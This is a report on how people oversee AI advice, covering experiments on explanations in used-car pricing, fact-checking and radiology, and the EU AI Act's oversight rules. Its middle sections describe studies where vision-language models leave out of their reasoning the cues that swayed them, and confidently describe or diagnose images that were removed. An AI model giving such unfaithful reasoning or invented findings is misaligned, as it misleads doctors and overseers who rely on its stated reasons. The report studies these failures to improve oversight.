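The hardest case is a system that is more accurate than the person checking it. Suppose it errs on 2% of outputs, and a reader rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Her *d′* is about 1.5, much higher than that of the physicians in the Prinster experiment. Out of 1,000 outputs, she rejects 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so about nine in ten of her rejections are mistakes. If her own answer replaces each one she rejects, her employer may soon tell her to approve everything. But if a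 rejection only triggers a second look, 98 unnecessary checks might be worth doing to catch 12 errors.

### Used cars, photographs and specifications

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, was one of the first tests of how people use multimodal advice, and it was set outside medicine. In it, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Each saw 16 listings with photographs and specifications such as mileage and year. Three automotive experts had set the correct answers.

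GPT-5.1 assessed every listing three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict. Half also saw the two separate verdicts, and half of each group got written explanations. The combined verdict was right 75% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
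| Combined verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Combined verdict, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| All verdicts, explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

In this study, "appropriate reliance" is the share of correct decisions, which is the same as accuracy in a task with two possible answers. Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 points for people who saw only the combined verdict and by 3.8 points for those who saw all three. The overall effect was significant on a one-sided test.

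The improvement came from right advice, which people accepted 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. The published confidence interval for that difference runs from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four, so explanations could have helped people reject wrong advice a little or made them noticeably worse at it. *d′*, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong, was about 0.3 with or without explanations.

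Splitting the advice into separate verdicts had a clearer downside. Acceptance of right advice rose from 69.8% to 74.7%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%, and both changes were significant. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which was not significant. By the break-even rule, splitting the advice would lower accuracy if the AI erred on more than about 45% of listings.

When the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict, showing participants the separate verdicts raised their acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but also cut their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

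Participants seem to have treated agreement between the separate verdicts as confirmation, although both came from the same model and could share a mistake. The researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right equally often whether the separate ones agreed or not, so ignoring a conflict did participants no harm. This makes the result easy to interpret but limits how far it applies to real systems, where a conflict between modalities may well indicate an error. Participants also got no feedback that could teach them what a conflict meant, and each written explanation covered only its own verdict. The researchers suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict.

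The experiment also illustrates how hard it is to oversee a system that is more accurate than the people checking it. Every group would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and more than two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### Evidence that people can open

The car buyers could look at the photographs and specifications, but nothing in a listing settles what a fair price is. In a January 2026 fact-checking study, Warren and colleagues gave people material that came closer to settling the correct answer. They asked 208 people recruited online to consider eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty and two documents it had based the verdict on. Participants could click to open the documents. The AI was wrong on four claims. Participants chose between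 using its verdict and doing more research.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

None of the differences between the groups was significant, and *d′* was about 1.0 in all three, so explanations made little difference. These participants were much better than the car buyers at telling right advice from wrong, which Warren and colleagues attribute to the documents. Participants reported using the documents in 68% of decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three people never opened one.

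But everyone had the documents, so we can't tell from the study how people would have done without them. The claims may just have been easier to judge than car prices. In the paper's example, one document is a fact-check of the claim, and a radiologist can rarely get an answer so directly from a scan. "Do more research" is also a milder choice than rejecting a verdict, and a cautious person could pick it whenever she felt unsure.

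Explanations partly replaced the evidence. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with a written one. Opening fewer documents didn't measurably harm their decisions. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who got an explanation couldn't open the article at all, and they accepted 60% of wrong answers. Perhaps a written explanation does less harm when people can open the original, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

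In the pilot sessions, people with unlimited time tended to read the documents and ignore the AI, so the team changed the question and added a five-minute limit to get participants to pay attention to the AI. This suggests that an overseer with enough time and the original material may have little use for the AI's reasons.

### Reasons that didn't produce the answer

So far, this report has asked whether explanations help people decide. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes the fact-checking study, separates this usefulness from whether an explanation seems coherent to people and whether it is faithful. Written reasoning can be useful and seem coherent but still be unfaithful.

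This is possible because vision-language models generate text one piece of a word at a time, and each piece depends on the image, the question and everything written so far. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but so can anything in the image or the question that the reasoning doesn't mention. An explanation written after the answer, as in Xu's mole experiment, can't have influenced it.

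Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, looked for influences that models left out of their reasoning. They asked models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera and added an irrelevant cue, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. Each question had two versions, one with the cue favouring the right answer and one with it favouring the wrong answer. If a model got only the first right, the cue had probably swayed it. The team used GPT-4.1 to check whether the model's reasoning gave the cue as a reason.

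Most models almost never mentioned the cue. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, mentioned it much more often, but even they were less likely to mention cues in the image than cues in the text, which is a bad sign for explanations of scans. Some of the reasoning did contain a visible sign of error. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A careful reader would catch that, but Spitzer's radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with its flawed steps on the screen as without them.

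In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images that had been removed. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models of the time confidently described the missing images in more than 60% of cases on average. When asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, more often than normal results. The team also trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10%, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

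These results mean that a detailed, confident description of a scan is weak evidence that the model used the scan. They don't prove that models ignore images they are given, and the text-only model's success partly reflects a badly designed benchmark.

Other studies have tested models that did receive an image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tested systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, then swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite answer. Four systems kept about half of their originally correct answers, even though those answers were wrong for the new X-ray. Another answered "yes" regardless of the image. A chest X-ray model in *CheXthought* (2026) did much better on a related test. When researchers blacked out the part of the X-ray that showed a finding, the model still reported the finding in only 6% of cases.

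Training may reduce the problem further. The method in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) stopped a model from inventing findings on blank images. The model still invented some findings when given a real image of the right kind but the wrong one, which in a hospital could be another patient's X-ray. The model also refused to answer questions about some valid images.

A stricter test, proposed by Basu (2026) in *Position, Not Provenance*, is to change a clinical detail in a medical model's reasoning and feed the altered text back to the model. If the detail should matter but the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) found that people followed the rules they had stated for their own judgements, while vision-language models did not, although people can also fail to know their own reasons.

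In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) would discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They argue that step-by-step text makes a system look like a thinking colleague, and that people who also believe it knows more than they do will defer to it. They accept that generating the steps can make answers more accurate. They did not test their argument experimentally, and Spitzer's results give it little support.

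### When a faithful reason supports a wrong answer

Even if developers made every explanation faithful, an explanation would expose an error only if the reader could recognise the reason as a bad one. Most doctors, for example, would dismiss a pneumonia diagnosis based on the hospital's label in the corner of the film.

However, many errors are based on plausible reasons, as in the misleading cases in Kayser's experiment. If a model wrongly diagnoses bleeding from white patches that really are in the image, a faithful explanation will cite the patches, just as it would if the diagnosis were correct. As models improve, absurd reasons should become rarer, so a growing share of the remaining errors may have plausible ones.

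Even absurd reasons may not be enough, since Jabbour's clinicians did only slightly better when they could see the biased models' heatmaps.

### Validated performance or explanations

Some researchers would therefore rely mainly on testing. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has long used treatments such as aspirin and lithium because there was good evidence that they worked, even though no one knew how, and that doctors can judge AI in the same way. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods couldn't reassure a doctor about an individual patient, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. Ghassemi also co-wrote the position paper by Afroogh and colleagues, who want qualified experts to check AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify systems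 without making claims about how they work inside.

The experiments give this view some support, because explanations helped so little when the AI was wrong. But validation gives an average, so a doctor can't use it to tell which patients the system is wrong about. The average may also be misleading if the reference diagnoses contain the same bias as the model, as they could where doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women.

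The case for explanations doesn't depend only on whether they help people catch individual errors. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand how a system behaves and justify their own decisions. Explanations also help people contest decisions. Suppose a system gives a patient low priority partly because her record shows no earlier cancer, but she has had cancer. If she sees that reason, she can catch the error because she has information the system lacks. A score alone would give her nothing specific to dispute. But if the stated reason is unfaithful, correcting her record may not change the decision.

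### Checking one answer and auditing a model

The case for explanations is stronger in auditing, where someone looks for faults across many outputs. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, so the two sides disagree less about this use than about what to show a doctor who is seeing a single patient.

A made-up example shows why many heatmaps reveal a faulty model more reliably than one does. Suppose a sound pneumonia model's heatmap centres on bone in 20% of X-rays, and a faulty model's does so in 40%. A doctor who sees one such map learns little about whether the model is faulty, since a sound model also produces them regularly. An auditor who looks at 100 maps can expect about 20 from a sound model and 40 from a faulty one. If she calls a model faulty whenever she counts 30 or more, she will misjudge either kind only 1% or 2% of the time. She can also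 choose cases with known answers and work without a patient waiting.

Reviewing more cases doesn't make an unfaithful explanation reliable. An auditor of the brain-age network that Siegel and colleagues examined would have reached opposite conclusions about the ventricles depending on which heatmap method she used, however many scans she looked at. It is safer to change the input and see how the answer changes, as in the tests with missing, swapped and blacked-out images, because these tests don't depend on the model's explanations. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image, because a model whose answers barely change isn't basing them on the image.

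Hospitals could run a version of this test on individual cases. Software would rerun the model without the scan and warn the doctor if the diagnosis stayed the same. The warning would alert her that the model may not have relied on the scan, which the written explanation might not reveal. It wouldn't prove an error, since a patient's history can be enough to suggest the right diagnosis. The check would also take extra computing time, and doctors might learn to ignore the warnings if they appeared too often.

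### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act names as automation bias. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as one thing to take into account, but it doesn't itself require a reason with every answer.

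Awareness alone looks like a weak remedy. It didn't protect Skitka's students, and videos about AI's weaknesses had no significant effect on the errors of Rezazade Mehrizi's radiologists. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. The Act's requirement for effective oversight is more promising because a provider can measure how often users reject wrong outputs.

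Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

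The requirement could also become narrower for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well, and it can limit Article 14 for those products. The technical standards to help providers show compliance are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management.
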